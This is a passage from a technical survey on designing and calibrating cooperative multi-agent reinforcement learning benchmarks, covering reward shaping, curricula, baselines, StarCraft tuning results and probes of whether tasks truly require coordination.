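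Keddouri, Houhou and colleagues (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested reward shaping on foraging with three agents and two items on an 8 by 8 grid. The shaping used hand-designed features, including nearness to food and readiness for a joint load, which a small language model weighted from a written instruction. Success meant collecting at least one item. QMIX teams succeeded in 0.1% of episodes without shaping and about 95% with it. Sampled episodes from one shaped team lasted an average of 48.7 of 50 steps, so that team probably seldom collected both items.

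The readiness feature encodes much of the solution because it directs agents to gather around the same item. Keddouri and colleagues acknowledge that fixed weights on the same features would plausibly have worked without a language model. VDN teams could also solve the sparse-reward task without shaping, succeeding in about half of their episodes.

The guarantee also requires a potential that stays fixed during training. When the researchers let the model revise the weights after every episode, QMIX's success rate on Spread was 15.2%, compared with 74.4% without shaping. QMIX learns from thousands of stored episodes, and their rewards still reflected the old weights. Smoothing the changes to the weights raised the rate to 86.7%. In foraging, where the team almost never succeeded without shaping, the success rate reached 95.0% even when the weights changed after every episode.

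Wu and colleagues found smaller gains from a fixed potential. On 10x10-2p-1f, it lowered QMIX's best return from 0.85 to 0.76. On 15x15-3p-4f, it raised MAPPO from 0.75 to 0.84 but left QMIX at 0.06. Their method, in which language models propose new potentials and short training runs test them, brought MAPPO to 0.98. They report that the initial diagnosis, search and tests used about 22 million steps on top of the final run's 10 million, so part of the gain may come from extra training.

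### Curricula that start near success

A curriculum leaves the reward alone and changes where episodes begin. For their sparse version of Spread, Chen and colleagues start training on easy arrangements, such as agents already close to the landmarks. Let *p* be the uniform distribution over all arrangements φ, *q* the distribution used for training, and *V* the success rate of policy π. Chen and colleagues show that

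$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[V(\varphi,\pi)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}[V(\varphi,\pi)] + \mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[V(\varphi,\pi)\,\log\frac{p(\varphi)}{q(\varphi)}\right]$$

Ordinary training raises the first term on the right. Spreading *q* towards the full range of arrangements raises the second term, but an arrangement counts only to the extent that the team already succeeds on it. Whenever the team masters an arrangement, the method creates new ones nearby, moves them away from those already solved, and discards impossible ones. It also increases the number of agents gradually, mixing small and large teams during each transition.

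The method performed well on tasks where other methods rarely received a reward. In Lock-and-Return, two agents must lock two boxes and then return to where they started. The method succeeded in 97.3% of episodes, while none of the four baselines averaged more than 5%. With four agents and four boxes, it succeeded in 97.0%. On a map with narrow doors, it covered 97.2% of the landmarks, but 0% when the researchers stopped discarding impossible arrangements.

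A curriculum that starts agents near success reveals where success lies, because the designer has to know which starting points are almost solved. The environment must also be able to start from any chosen state and check whether that state is possible. In foraging, all the agents could begin beside one item, but they would still have to learn to load at the same moment. In the warehouse, a loaded robot could begin one step from the goal. The first stages would then involve no teamwork, and the robots would encounter blocked aisles only once their starting points had moved further back.

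## Tuning difficulty so that training methods separate

A benchmark separates training methods only within a limited range of difficulty. In the hardest three-player foraging task that Papadopoulos and colleagues ran, on an 11 by 11 grid, ten of the eleven methods scored 0, so the task cannot be used to rank them.

Designers often aim for a difficulty at which independent learners fail and centralised methods succeed. A task can produce this gap for reasons that have little to do with cooperation, for example because only one of the methods is allowed to exchange messages, or because nobody tuned the baseline.

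### What each setting changes

Most cooperative tasks have the same few settings, and each of them favours a different kind of method.

| Setting | Harder when | Advantage that mainly grows |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty relative to reward | the penalty rises | representing joint-action values |
| Agents required for a reward | more have to act together | exploration, and representation beyond pairs |
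| Team size | agents join | information during training |
| Sight range | agents see less | information while acting |
| Starting positions | they vary at random | information while acting |
| Horizon | episodes get shorter | information while acting, and exploration |
| Shared capacity | fewer agents fit | representation, or seeing others' choices |

Sight range most directly controls how useful messages are. Two agents on different random cells of a 10 by 10 grid see each other 7% of the time if their sight extends one cell in each direction, 19% with two cells and 48% with four. If every agent sees everything, neither messages nor a central critic add information. Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) used a simulated football game of this kind in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, and point out that independent PPO and MAPPO are the same algorithm there.

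Episode length matters because agents can learn by watching one another. In the two-robot crate task, a message is worth 0.5 when the episode lasts one step and nothing when it lasts two. Random starts matter too, because a team that always starts in the same place can memorise its moves. Even with random starts, agents may still not need messages. In Hallway, for example, they can coordinate by using a fixed arrival time.

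Team size is the hardest setting to interpret because extra agents make the shared reward noisier for each independent learner and also multiply the joint actions that a central controller has to consider. Yu and colleagues' results on the card game Hanabi show the first effect. Players see everyone's cards except their own, and the best possible score is 25. MAPPO's critic also sees the player's own cards during training. The table gives average scores.

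| Players | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.00 | 23.89 |
| 3 | 23.25 | 23.77 |
| 4 | 22.52 | 23.57 |
| 5 | 20.75 | 23.04 |

The central critic makes no real difference with two players but adds 2.3 points with five. The two methods differ only in the critic's input, so the gap measures how much the extra information helps during training. Testing only one of these team sizes would have missed that the benefit depends on the number of players.

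### Reference points

To interpret a score, the designer needs to know what a team could earn by giving up and the most it could earn. Six reference points cover this range.

| Reference point | What the designer can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Do-nothing policy | what a team earns by giving up |
| Random policy | whether early experience pushes learners towards inactivity |
| Tuned independent learner | how much the team can achieve without any central information |
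| Centralised training with local execution | what extra information during training adds |
| Central controller that learns | what complete information while acting adds, if the learner can handle the joint actions |
| Planner's optimum | how much return is possible |

The fixed policies come first because they need no training. If random actions earn less than doing nothing, as in MACO's Aloha task, learners may settle on inactivity. *Inaugural MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2025* (2025) reports results for both policies on its Wildfire task, along with two simple rules named "smallest" and "largest", presumably after the fire that an agent fights first.

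| Policy | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | −2.54 | −4.20 | −6.00 |
| Random | −1.23 | −2.38 | −4.27 |
| "Smallest" rule | 5.23 | 6.46 | −0.34 |
| "Largest" rule | 4.52 | 3.26 | −2.80 |
| Submission based on a language model | 3.75 | 3.97 | crashed |

Random actions scored higher than inactivity in all three scenarios, so this task doesn't reward inactivity. The two rules are needed to interpret the submission's positive scores, which covered only 77% of the distance from random play to the "smallest" rule in the first scenario and 72% in the second. The submission's total leaves out the crash, which amounts to a score of 0 in a scenario where every baseline scored below 0.

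For scores that are comparable across settings, a designer can place each return *G* between a floor and the optimum:

$$s = \frac{G - G_{\text{floor}}}{G_{\text{optimum}} - G_{\text{floor}}}$$

The floor is the score of the do-nothing policy or the random policy, whichever performs better. A score of 0 then means that the trained policy does no better than this floor, and 1 means that it cannot improve further.

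A planner can compute a centralised optimum, for a controller that sees all observations, or a decentralised optimum, for agents that act on their own observations. In the one-step crate task these are 1 and 0.5 respectively. The decentralised optimum is the fairer target for independent learners, but it is much harder to compute. *COGNAC* (Sintes and Bušić) cites the theorem that finding it is NEXP-complete even for two agents, and the known exact methods for such problems take exponential time or worse. In practice, designers can compute it only for very small versions of a task.

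Calibration therefore starts with the smallest version that still has the property of interest. The designer computes the optimum, runs the fixed policies, and then trains the learners, giving each the same number of steps and trial configurations. The reported score comes from fresh runs of the best configuration, because the best of many trial runs would overstate it. Finally, the designer varies one setting across its range and publishes the whole curve. The useful settings are those where the tuned independent learner ends well below the optimum and at least one method comes close to it.

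### An invented example

Suppose *k* robots stand around a crate, and the designer varies *k*. At each step, every robot chooses one of four actions, one of which is to lift. The team earns 10 if all *k* lift, loses 1 if only some do, and gets 0 if none do. The robots observe nothing, so no method can benefit from better information. Each method learns from 2,000 steps of random actions, then always takes the actions with the highest estimated value.

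With two robots, lifting beside a random partner earns 1.75 on average, while any other action loses 0.25, so independent learners learn to lift. With four robots, lifting loses 0.83 on average and the other actions lose 0.58, so independent learners stop lifting. VDN fails in the same way, because when it fits a sum of individual values to random data, it ranks each robot's actions by the same averages.

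A method that stores the value of each joint action needs only one complete lift during training. Four robots complete a lift about eight times in 2,000 steps, but eight robots do so once in 65,536 steps on average, so 97% of 2,000-step training runs include no complete lift.

| Average reward per step | 2 robots | 4 robots | 8 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random policy | 0.25 | −0.64 | −0.90 |
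| Independent learner that averages | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| VDN | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent learner that keeps its best result | 10 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Joint-action values in training, local execution | 10 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Central controller that learns | 10 | 10 | 0.3 |
| Planner's optimum | 10 | 10 | 10 |

With two robots there is no gap between the training methods, with four the gap is as large as possible, and with eight every learner fails. The planner's row matters most in the eight-robot column, because without it the designer could not tell whether the task was hard or impossible.

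At four robots, VDN fails despite training centrally, while distributed Q-learning, the independent method that keeps its best result, succeeds. A designer who included only independent Q-learning and a coordination graph would have wrongly concluded that the task requires central training. Random rewards would mislead distributed Q-learning because it is optimistic, but they would also make learning harder for the joint-value methods, which have only about eight samples for each of the 256 joint actions.

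Only a narrow range of difficulty is useful. With three robots, lifting is ahead by only 0.13, so noise can reverse the ranking. With five, 86% of the joint-value runs succeed, but with six only 39% do, and the average score then mostly reflects luck. The range also shifts with the training budget. After 200,000 random steps, 95% of the runs with eight robots would have included a complete lift, so a difficulty level means little unless the number of steps is given.

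Papadopoulos and colleagues' results include tasks at both extremes of difficulty. In Pistonball, where a row of pistons pushes a ball to the left, QMIX, QPLEX, MAA2C and MAPPO all scored between 990.7 and 991.6. In Overcooked, where two cooks prepare and deliver soups, no method averaged more than 0.13 in the kitchen called Coordination Ring after 100 million steps. A second kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, did separate the methods. MAA2C scored 488 there and MAPPO scored 0.3. QMIX scored 300 with a spread of 300, which suggests that some of its runs solved the task and others earned nothing.

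### Redundancy as a setting with a known optimum

Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026), in *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, calibrated a task in much this way. An engineering system has four components that wear out, and one agent per component decides when to inspect and repair it. The system works as long as at least *k* components work, so every component is essential when *k* = 4 and any one is enough when *k* = 1. The agents together try to minimise long-term costs, which include a fixed cost for starting an intervention and a penalty when the system fails.

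With four components, the problem is small enough for SARSOP, a planner that works with probabilities over the hidden states. SARSOP computes a lower and an upper bound on the best possible value and stops improving the plan when the two meet. The researchers could therefore measure how far each learner fell short of a near-optimal central plan.

The decentralised methods had an average shortfall of 0.3% with *k* = 4 and 10.3% with *k* = 1. The best method still fell short by 6.3% with *k* = 1. The trend held when the researchers removed the fixed cost of interventions and when they changed the failure penalty.

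Spare components make coordination harder. Suppose a system has two broken components, each repair costs 1, and a system failure costs 5. If the system needs both components, each agent does better by repairing than by waiting, and two repairs are also best for the team. If it needs only one, a single repair is best for the team, at a cost of 1. But when an agent's partner chooses at random, the agent's expected cost is 1.5 if it repairs and 3 if it waits. Both agents therefore repair, which raises the team's cost to 2.

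Neither VDN nor QMIX can represent these costs, because repairing is better when the partner waits and worse when the partner repairs. Bhustali and colleagues reached the same conclusion about value decomposition using their own one-step maintenance game.

The decentralised learners consistently beat optimised maintenance rules, so comparing them only with such rules would not have revealed the shortfall. Earlier benchmarks with up to 100 components had no stronger baseline. However, SARSOP's plan uses every component's inspection results, while each decentralised agent sees less. Part of the 10.3% shortfall may therefore be unavoidable for any decentralised team, and the comparison doesn't show how much.

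### Messages that only one method may use

When coordination graphs beat QMIX on MACO, the cause may be their pairwise values or the messages their agents exchange while acting. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) note in a caption in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* that deep coordination graphs are not fully decentralised during execution, but benchmark tables rarely mark which methods are.

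The hunting task with the coin toss, from *Deep Coordination Graphs*, isolates the effect of messages. A single agent can catch a prey, and failed catches carry no penalty, so relative overgeneralisation does not arise. An indicator in a random corner of the grid shows whether a catch currently earns 1 or −1, and agents can read it only from the nine cells closest to that corner.

An agent acting alone has to find the indicator and then drive prey towards it, because the agent can see when a catch will be rewarded only if it is near the indicator. A team that shares observations needs only one agent at the indicator, so the others can hunt anywhere and catch prey when the coin is favourable.

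Independent Q-learning, VDN, QMIX and QTRAN did no better than the first strategy allows. The fully connected coordination graph came close to the best possible return. Line, ring and star graphs scored lower but still clearly beat the methods without messages, as expected when only some agents have an edge to the one at the indicator.

QTRAN is the most informative of these methods because it did learn to hunt in Pursuit with a penalty of 2, but scored no better than VDN and QMIX in the coin task. The researchers attribute the coin-task result to a constraint that makes QTRAN's policy consistent with a sum of individual values. The constraint also makes each agent act only on its own observations, so a richer value function during training could not supply the missing information.

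The coin task shows that messages alone can produce a large gap, but it doesn't reveal how much of the gap on any MACO task comes from messages. For that, a designer would need all four combinations:

| | No messages while acting | Observations shared while acting |
|---|---|---|
| Individual values only | VDN, QMIX | QMIX with an implicit coordination graph |
| Joint-action values | POW, QTRAN (in training only) | deep coordination graph |

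In the original MACO experiments, Wang and colleagues compared methods from the top left and the bottom right. They also tested Weighted QMIX, which belongs partly in the bottom left because it uses a central network during training, but it also fails when penalties are large. They did not report results for an independent learner, a random policy or a planner's optimum. Later experiments with shared observations covered the top right, and their results suggest that messages explain most of the gap in Gather and almost none of it in Pursuit.

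Böhmer and colleagues defend letting agents communicate. They argue that researchers often choose decentralised policies only because there are too many joint actions, and that power grids, factories and many computer games would allow communication. For such applications, comparing QMIX with a coordination graph shows which system gets more reward. The comparison is weaker evidence of which method learns to coordinate better, so a benchmark should state whether agents may communicate and report results separately for methods with and without communication.

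### Tasks built around one weakness

The people who design these tasks often also design the winning method, as with MACO, Hallway and the hunting tasks in *Deep Coordination Graphs*. Each task exposes a weakness that their method fixes, so a win there is weak evidence of how the method would do elsewhere.

The defence is that a diagnostic task should isolate one weakness. A researcher who wants to know whether a method copes with miscoordination penalties learns more from a task like the climbing game, where nothing else is difficult, than from a battle simulation, where a defeat could have many causes.

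A diagnostic task needs a setting where the weakness it tests for has no effect. The Pursuit penalty sweep has one, a penalty of 0, at which VDN matched the coordination graph. MACO fixes one penalty for each task, so its results cannot show whether the penalty caused a failure. Researchers should also test other remedies for the weakness, such as the hysteretic and lenient learners missing from the MACO comparisons.

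Even a good diagnostic task doesn't show how often the weakness matters elsewhere. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that independent PPO failed in the hunting task with a penalty of 2, but matched or beat QMIX on difficult StarCraft maps. They therefore questioned whether relative overgeneralisation matters in practice. Their evidence covers only StarCraft, where an agent that attacks alone usually still does some damage, so it doesn't show whether the problem matters in tasks such as lifting or simultaneous repair.

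They also suggest why the difficulty might disappear. A battle lasts many steps, so a hard simultaneous decision can become a series of easier ones in which agents respond to what others have already done. If this is right, a designer who wants to test simultaneous coordination should keep agents from correcting a mistake at the next step, for example by ending the attempt when one agent acts too early, as Hallway does.

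### Independent PPO on StarCraft

The StarCraft results also show how much tuning can change a comparison. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested independent PPO on 16 maps, and on three difficult ones it clearly beat both QMIX and the MAPPO results from an anonymous benchmark of the same year. A year later, Yu and colleagues reran the same methods and gave QMIX as large a tuning search as the PPO methods. The table gives median win rates in percent after up to 10 million steps.

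| Map | Independent PPO, 2020 | MAPPO, 2020 | Independent PPO, 2021 | MAPPO, 2021 | QMIX, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 80 | 0 | 98 | 100 | 84 |
| 6h vs 8z | 60 | 9 | 84 | 88 | 9 |
| 3s5z vs 3s6z | 90 | 80 | 83 | 84 | 83 |

On the corridor map, MAPPO went from never winning in the 2020 results to always winning in later ones, although the method's name and the map stayed the same. Anyone relying on the earlier results would have concluded that a central critic harms performance.

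Some of the difference probably comes from the critic's input. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that their agents did substantially worse on hard maps when they replaced the local critics with ones that saw the full state. Yu and colleagues found that joining all agents' observations to form the critic's input works badly, especially with many agents, because the input becomes very large. StarCraft's global state is smaller but leaves out details that an agent can observe, such as which actions it can take. Yu and colleagues' best critics received both the global state and the agent's own observation.

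The number of batches and the number of times the data was reused mattered as much. Single-agent training commonly splits the data into 32 or 64 batches and reuses it for tens of rounds. MAPPO did best on 22 of 23 maps when it used all the data as one batch, and with four batches it failed on every map in that test. Reusing the data for 15 rounds instead of 5 or 10 also led to worse policies, perhaps because large updates make the other agents' behaviour change too quickly. A researcher who uses default settings from single-agent work may therefore produce a weak MAPPO baseline without noticing.

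The choice of independent learner matters too. Independent Q-learning did worse than independent PPO on the StarCraft maps, and so did independent PPO without its limit on the size of each policy update. Lowering the learning rate did not make up for removing the limit. Reports that "independent learning fails" should therefore specify the algorithm, and the reference set should include a tuned independent PPO.

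Yu and colleagues' independent PPO came within a few points of MAPPO on most of the 23 maps. The clearest exception was a battle of 27 units against 30, where MAPPO won 94% of games, independent PPO 70% and QMIX 39%. Team size alone doesn't explain the gap, because both PPO methods won every game in a battle of 25 against 25. Some StarCraft maps are poor tests of coordination because policies that ignore most of their observations can solve them, so near-equal scores there are weak evidence of what independent learning can do in general.

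Newer comparisons have not settled the question. Papadopoulos and colleagues' 2025 comparison could not settle it because it left out independent PPO. In 2026, Bhustali and colleagues found almost no loss from decentralisation when every component was essential, but a clear loss when most were spare. They also cite earlier theory and experiments showing that central critics do not always help.

### Scaling up a network of computers

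COGNAC, a 2025 suite of cooperative tasks on networks, lets designers vary a task's size and the connections between its agents. Its tasks include fighting fires along a row or grid of houses, reaching agreement by voting, and routing goods through a network. In another task, *SysAdmin Network*, each agent looks after one computer, which can be good, faulty or dead. Jobs take about four steps on a good computer and eight on a faulty one, and faults spread to neighbouring computers. At each step, an agent can do nothing or reboot its computer, which usually repairs it but destroys the progress of its current job.

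An agent whose faulty computer is about to finish a job would gain by waiting, but the fault may spread to neighbouring computers. The number of neighbours therefore determines how much coordination the task needs. Without connections, the task splits into separate one-agent problems. Sintes and Bušić also varied the share of possible connections present in their ten-agent voting task and measured how this changed the final reward of independent Q-learning.

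The size of the problem grows quickly. Each computer has nine possible states and two actions, so the team faces these numbers:

| Computers | Joint states | Joint actions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6,561 | 16 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 1,024 |
| 50 | about 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.1 quadrillion |

A designer could compute the optimal plan for four computers, compare the learners with it, and then add computers while keeping the number of neighbours constant. For larger networks, fixed rules have to replace the planner as the baseline. Sintes and Bušić included rule-based baselines in experiments at several sizes.

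Doing nothing is a better baseline here than in Sensor or Pursuit, because idle agents still finish jobs until their computers fail. Agents that reboot at every step never finish a job. At a fault rate of 15% per step, a healthy computer without faulty neighbours runs for about seven steps before its first fault, so doing nothing looks strong in a short episode but weak over the default 100 steps.

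*COGNAC* reports that independent PPO found the best joint policies in its experiments and still worked on large networks with little tuning. Independent Q-learning needed much more training. Standard methods with centralised training, and full central control, learned more slowly and less stably and did not carry over well to larger networks. Designers usually look for benchmarks where centralised training does better, but it would be a mistake to reject the suite for this reason, since real networks may well favour independent learners.

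Some of the weakness of centralised training came from the implementation. When Sintes and Bušić gave all MAPPO agents one shared policy network, training became more stable and much faster. InforMARL, which passes information along the network's connections, also learned faster at scale. However, it needs the full state, the layout of the network and extra communication, so comparing it with independent PPO again doesn't separate the effect of more information from the effect of better learning.

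Anyone reproducing these results has to choose the settings explicitly, because the SysAdmin documentation gives two different defaults for the job arrival rate, the fault rate, the rate at which computers die, and whether agents see their neighbours. Agents also receive individual rewards by default, which takes the task outside the Dec-POMDP model, but a separate option switches to one shared reward.

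When the optimum for a small network is unknown, independent PPO's lead has two possible explanations. The tasks may need little coordination beyond what each agent can learn alone, or every method, including independent PPO, may fall well short of what the network could achieve.

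## Checking whether a benchmark tests cooperation

A team can score highly on a cooperative benchmark by replaying moves memorised in training, regardless of what its agents see. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, found that this works on many maps of the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge.

### Winning battles without looking

Ellis and colleagues trained two versions each of MAPPO and QMIX. In the normal version, agents received the usual observations and the time step. In the other, they received only the time step and their own number, so they could learn only which action to take at each time step, which is called an open-loop policy. Both versions could still use the central state during training.

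An open-loop policy can be optimal if a task always starts in the same state and has no randomness, because the same actions then always lead to the same result. The original StarCraft maps come close to this, since every battle begins with the same units in the same places. On several maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z, open-loop MAPPO won as often as the normal version. On 27m vs 30m it did much worse but still won many battles. The open-loop versions of both methods failed on only four maps: corridor, 6h vs 8z, 3s5z vs 3s6z and 5m vs 6m.

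Independent PPO's wins over QMIX in 2020 came on three of these four maps, so memorised moves probably don't explain them. But MAPPO had its clearest advantage over independent PPO on 27m vs 30m, a map that teams can often win without using their observations.

The researchers also tried to predict the values that trained QMIX teams had learned from the time step alone, with every other input set to zero. The typical error was 5% to 10% of the average value for most of an episode and about 15% at its peak. This is weaker evidence than the open-loop victories, because a team's value may rise or fall predictably during a battle even if the best action at a given moment depends on what the agents see.

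Open-loop agents, which follow a fixed sequence of actions, may still coordinate. The sequence can have five units shooting at the same enemy, a combination the agents had to discover in training. The climbing game is hard because of coordination, even though it has nothing to observe. However, an open-loop solution shows that the agents never have to act on information their partners lack, which is the main difficulty the Dec-POMDP model is meant to capture.

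SMACv2 draws each team's units at random before every battle and varies their starting positions. The two teams start either as mirror images on opposite sides of the map or with the enemies surrounding the learning team. Each unit type also has its own sight and attack range. An open-loop policy did not learn on any of the new maps. MAPPO and independent PPO performed almost identically after 10 million training steps, with three runs per method, so MAPPO's central critic still added little on the redesigned maps.

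Randomness forces agents to use their observations, but it doesn't make them depend on one another. Ellis and colleagues call partial observability meaningful only if one agent sees something that another agent needs and cannot work out alone. To create this situation, they added a challenge in which the first agent to spot an enemy can always see it, while each teammate has a probability *p* of ever seeing it. QMIX and MAPPO came close to solving several battles of six units against five when *p* was 1, but their win rates were low when *p* was 0.

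This gap appeared only after the researchers made two other changes. They removed the list of available attacks that StarCraft agents normally receive, because agents can use it to tell which enemies are in range. While the agents had that list, the value of *p* made little difference. The researchers also added a sixth allied unit because five agents seemed too busy with the basics of fighting to benefit from choosing targets together.

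### Probing what trained teams do

Even in a tiny task, a designer can be wrong about what a high score requires. In the two-step crate task, robot 1 seems to need memory at the second step, because the lamp is dark by then. But the team can earn the full return of 1 without memory if robot 2 always tries the left bay first and the right bay second. A second step then happens only when the crate is on the right, so robot 1 can go right whenever the lamp is dark. Robot 2 doesn't need to watch its partner either.

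*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) looked for such shortcuts in 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks. The researchers trained independent PPO and MAPPO, each with and without a recurrent layer that gives the agents memory. They used ten random seeds, tuned the settings for each scenario and gave every agent its own network.

Their simplest probe is the memory gap, the difference in average return *J* between teams with memory and teams that react only to the current observation:

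$$\Delta = J(\pi_{\text{memory}}) - J(\pi_{\text{reactive}})$$

The researchers compare pairs of runs that share a seed and an algorithm, and use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the differences are reliably positive. In the crate task, the gap is 0 if both kinds of team learn an optimal policy.

The other probes use conditional mutual information. I(*X*; *Y* | *Z*) is the amount by which knowing *X* reduces the uncertainty about *Y* for someone who already knows *Z*. Dividing it by the remaining uncertainty about *Y* gives a number between 0 and 1. The use of history is

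$$I(H^i_t;\,A^i_t \mid O^i_t)$$

where *H* stands for what agent *i* remembers, *A* for its action and *O* for its current observation. Suppose robot 2 starts with a random bay and then tries the other one. Robot 1 now does use its memory at the second step. An observer who knows only that the lamp is dark would give even odds to left and right, but one who also knows what the lamp showed can predict the action with certainty. The normalised use of history at that step is therefore 1. The memory gap is still 0, because a team without memory can earn just as much with the fixed order. Tessera and colleagues therefore count memory as useful only if the gap is significant and the agents also use their history.

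Private information flow measures whether agent *i*'s information helps predict the action of agent *j*:

$$I(\tau^i_{t-1},O^i_t;\,A^j_t \mid \tau^j_{t-1},O^j_t)$$

Here τ is an agent's record of observations and actions up to the previous step. Same-step coupling asks whether two actions go together in a way that the current observations don't explain:

$$I(A^i_t;\,A^j_t \mid O^i_t,O^j_t)$$

If two neighbouring islands in Aloha take turns sending, and their queues don't reveal whose turn it is, an observer sees each island as equally likely to send or stay silent. An observer who learns that one island is sending knows that the other is silent, so the normalised coupling is 1.

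Influence over time measures how much agent *i*'s past adds to the prediction of agent *j*'s next action, averaged over an episode of *T* steps:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(\tau^i_{t-1};\,A^j_t \mid \tau^j_{t-1})$$

This formula leaves out agent *j*'s current observation, so it includes any effect agent *i* has through what agent *j* now sees. In the particle-world task Speaker-Listener, a stationary speaker knows the goal and guides a moving listener through a narrow message channel. Influence over time was above 0.15 in this task, higher than in the other two particle-world tasks.

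Estimates of mutual information are often above 0 even when two quantities are unrelated. Tessera and colleagues therefore shuffled each agent's actions within every episode and recomputed the probes. A probe passes if its value on the real data exceeds the average on the shuffled data. For each scenario they took the highest value over all agents and all versions of the two algorithms. This makes a pass by chance more likely, so a failed probe is more informative than a passed one. The table gives the number of scenarios that passed.

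| Suite | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information | Same-step coupling | Influence over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle world | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX battles, original StarCraft maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX battles, SMACv2 style | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax (several agents control one robot) | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
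| Overcooked V2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| All | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Agents used their history in all 37 scenarios, but memory raised the return in only 16. The particle world was the only suite in which every scenario passed every test, and it contributed only three scenarios, including Spread. SMACv2 was designed to make private information matter more than in SMAC, but two thirds of the maps in each style passed the test for this.

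### What the probes can establish

The memory gap depends on how hard the teams are to train as well as how much they need memory. A recurrent team can always ignore its memory, so the best recurrent policy is never worse than the best reactive one. Yet in 14 of the 21 scenarios without a significant gain, the median difference was negative. In one Overcooked kitchen, the teams with memory earned 220 less. Memory gave no gain in any of the eleven Overcooked V2 kitchens, although their designers had hidden information on purpose. The agents may not have needed memory there, or the recurrent networks may have been too hard to train.

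A positive gap is ambiguous too. Memory helped on all nine of the original StarCraft maps in the audit, although Ellis and colleagues had found that many maps of this kind can be won with open-loop play. Both results can hold because an agent with memory can count steps and replay a fixed sequence of actions, while a reactive agent without a clock cannot. Giving the reactive agents the time step as an input would separate this use of memory from remembering past observations.

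A more basic problem with private information flow is that its exact value is 0 for every decentralised team. When agents choose their actions separately, agent *j*'s action depends only on its own history, its current observation and its own random draw. Once that history and observation are known, knowing what agent *i* has seen doesn't help predict the action. Positive values can arise because researchers estimate the formula from limited data, which capture agent *j*'s history only roughly, so agent *i*'s information fills some of the gaps. The probe's results do vary with task design, since it passed in one of the five original Overcooked kitchens, where agents see everything, and in nine of eleven in Overcooked V2. Still, the count of 26 out of 37 is weak evidence that agents needed each other's private information.

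Tessera and colleagues stress that all their probes describe the policies these algorithms learned, and that other algorithms could give different results on the same task. For example, two teams that win every game of Hallway, one by exchanging signals and the other by entering at a fixed step, would produce different probe values. In Hanabi, memory brought no significant gain even though the game has hidden cards. The researchers attribute this to their algorithms' failure to benefit from recurrent networks there.

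Even so, the probes can predict how a team behaves. Reactive agents in Spread relied more on their current observations than agents in Simple Reference, a task in which partners tell each other their goals. Adding noise to the observations reduced the return more in Spread.

### Counting failures of coordination

In many tasks, a designer can count coordination failures directly instead of estimating information. *Coordination Matters* introduces the Spatial Task Allocation Testbed for this purpose. Agents choose jobs scattered over a grid, travel to them and complete them. If several agents choose the same job, the closest one keeps it and the others stand idle for one step. All agents see everything, so differences between methods don't come from what the agents can observe.

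The researchers record four quantities. The first is the number of duplicate choices, which are jobs that more than one agent picks at the same step. Forced idling is the number of agents that lose such a contest. Assignment diversity is the number of different jobs that agents keep after the contests, and throughput is the number of completed jobs divided by the episode length.

If five free agents choose jobs 1, 1, 1, 2 and 3, one job is duplicated, two agents stand idle, and the diversity is three. If they choose 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, two jobs are duplicated, but the number of idle agents and the diversity stay the same. Forced idling therefore measures the loss more directly than the number of duplicated jobs. Once the number of choosing agents is known, diversity adds no information beyond forced idling, because each of those agents either keeps a job or stands idle.

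Of 276 pairs of methods compared across nine configurations, 121 had average returns that differed by at most 1%. Among those 121 pairs, 31 differed at least twofold in duplicate choices and 38 differed at least twofold in forced idling. In the smallest configuration, for example, independent PPO had an average return of 214.9 and MAA2C had 213.8, but MAA2C's agents made about five times as many duplicate choices per decision (0.207 compared with 0.040).

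The rewards suggest that this large ratio between two small numbers matters little. Each agent loses 1 point per step unless it completes a job. With five agents and twelve jobs, an episode is worth about 500 points. Even if one idle step makes the episode a step longer, the team loses only about 5 points, or 1%.

The researchers tested the effect of a stronger incentive by retraining three methods with an extra penalty of 1 for each agent that lost a contest. They then scored the teams on the original reward.

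| Method | Change in duplicate choices | Duplicate-choice rate with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| FDQN (central control) | −22.4% | 0.076 |
| QMIX | −11.7% | 0.124 |
| Independent Q-learning | −3.8% | 0.233 |

The original return changed by less than 0.4% for every method. The duplicate-choice rate differed by a factor of three between central control and independent learning, while the returns of the same methods without the penalty were within about 3% of one another. For the score to reflect the division of labour, a designer would have to make lost steps lower the score more.

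The same approach gives mixed results on older benchmarks. In two-agent foraging with full sight, MAPPO and independent Q-learning had returns of 0.984 and 0.994, but the independent learners had 65% fewer failed attempts to load and collected food 16% faster. Foraging doesn't penalise failed attempts, so they barely affect the return. Another measure is the number of synchronisation failures, in which the agents beside an item are together strong enough to load it but not all of them try. Among teams with limited sight and nearly equal returns, independent Q-learning again had far fewer of these failures.

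In the small warehouse with four robots, MAPPO's robots had 0.16% of their forward moves blocked, compared with 2.27% for independent PPO. But they delivered only 0.12 shelves per episode, while independent PPO delivered 2.7, so their low rate of blocked moves was a sign of inactivity. Both teams had learned very little compared with the MAPPO teams that delivered 27 shelves there in 2020. Both methods ran on default settings that were not tuned for the warehouse, so these results are weak evidence about which method is better.

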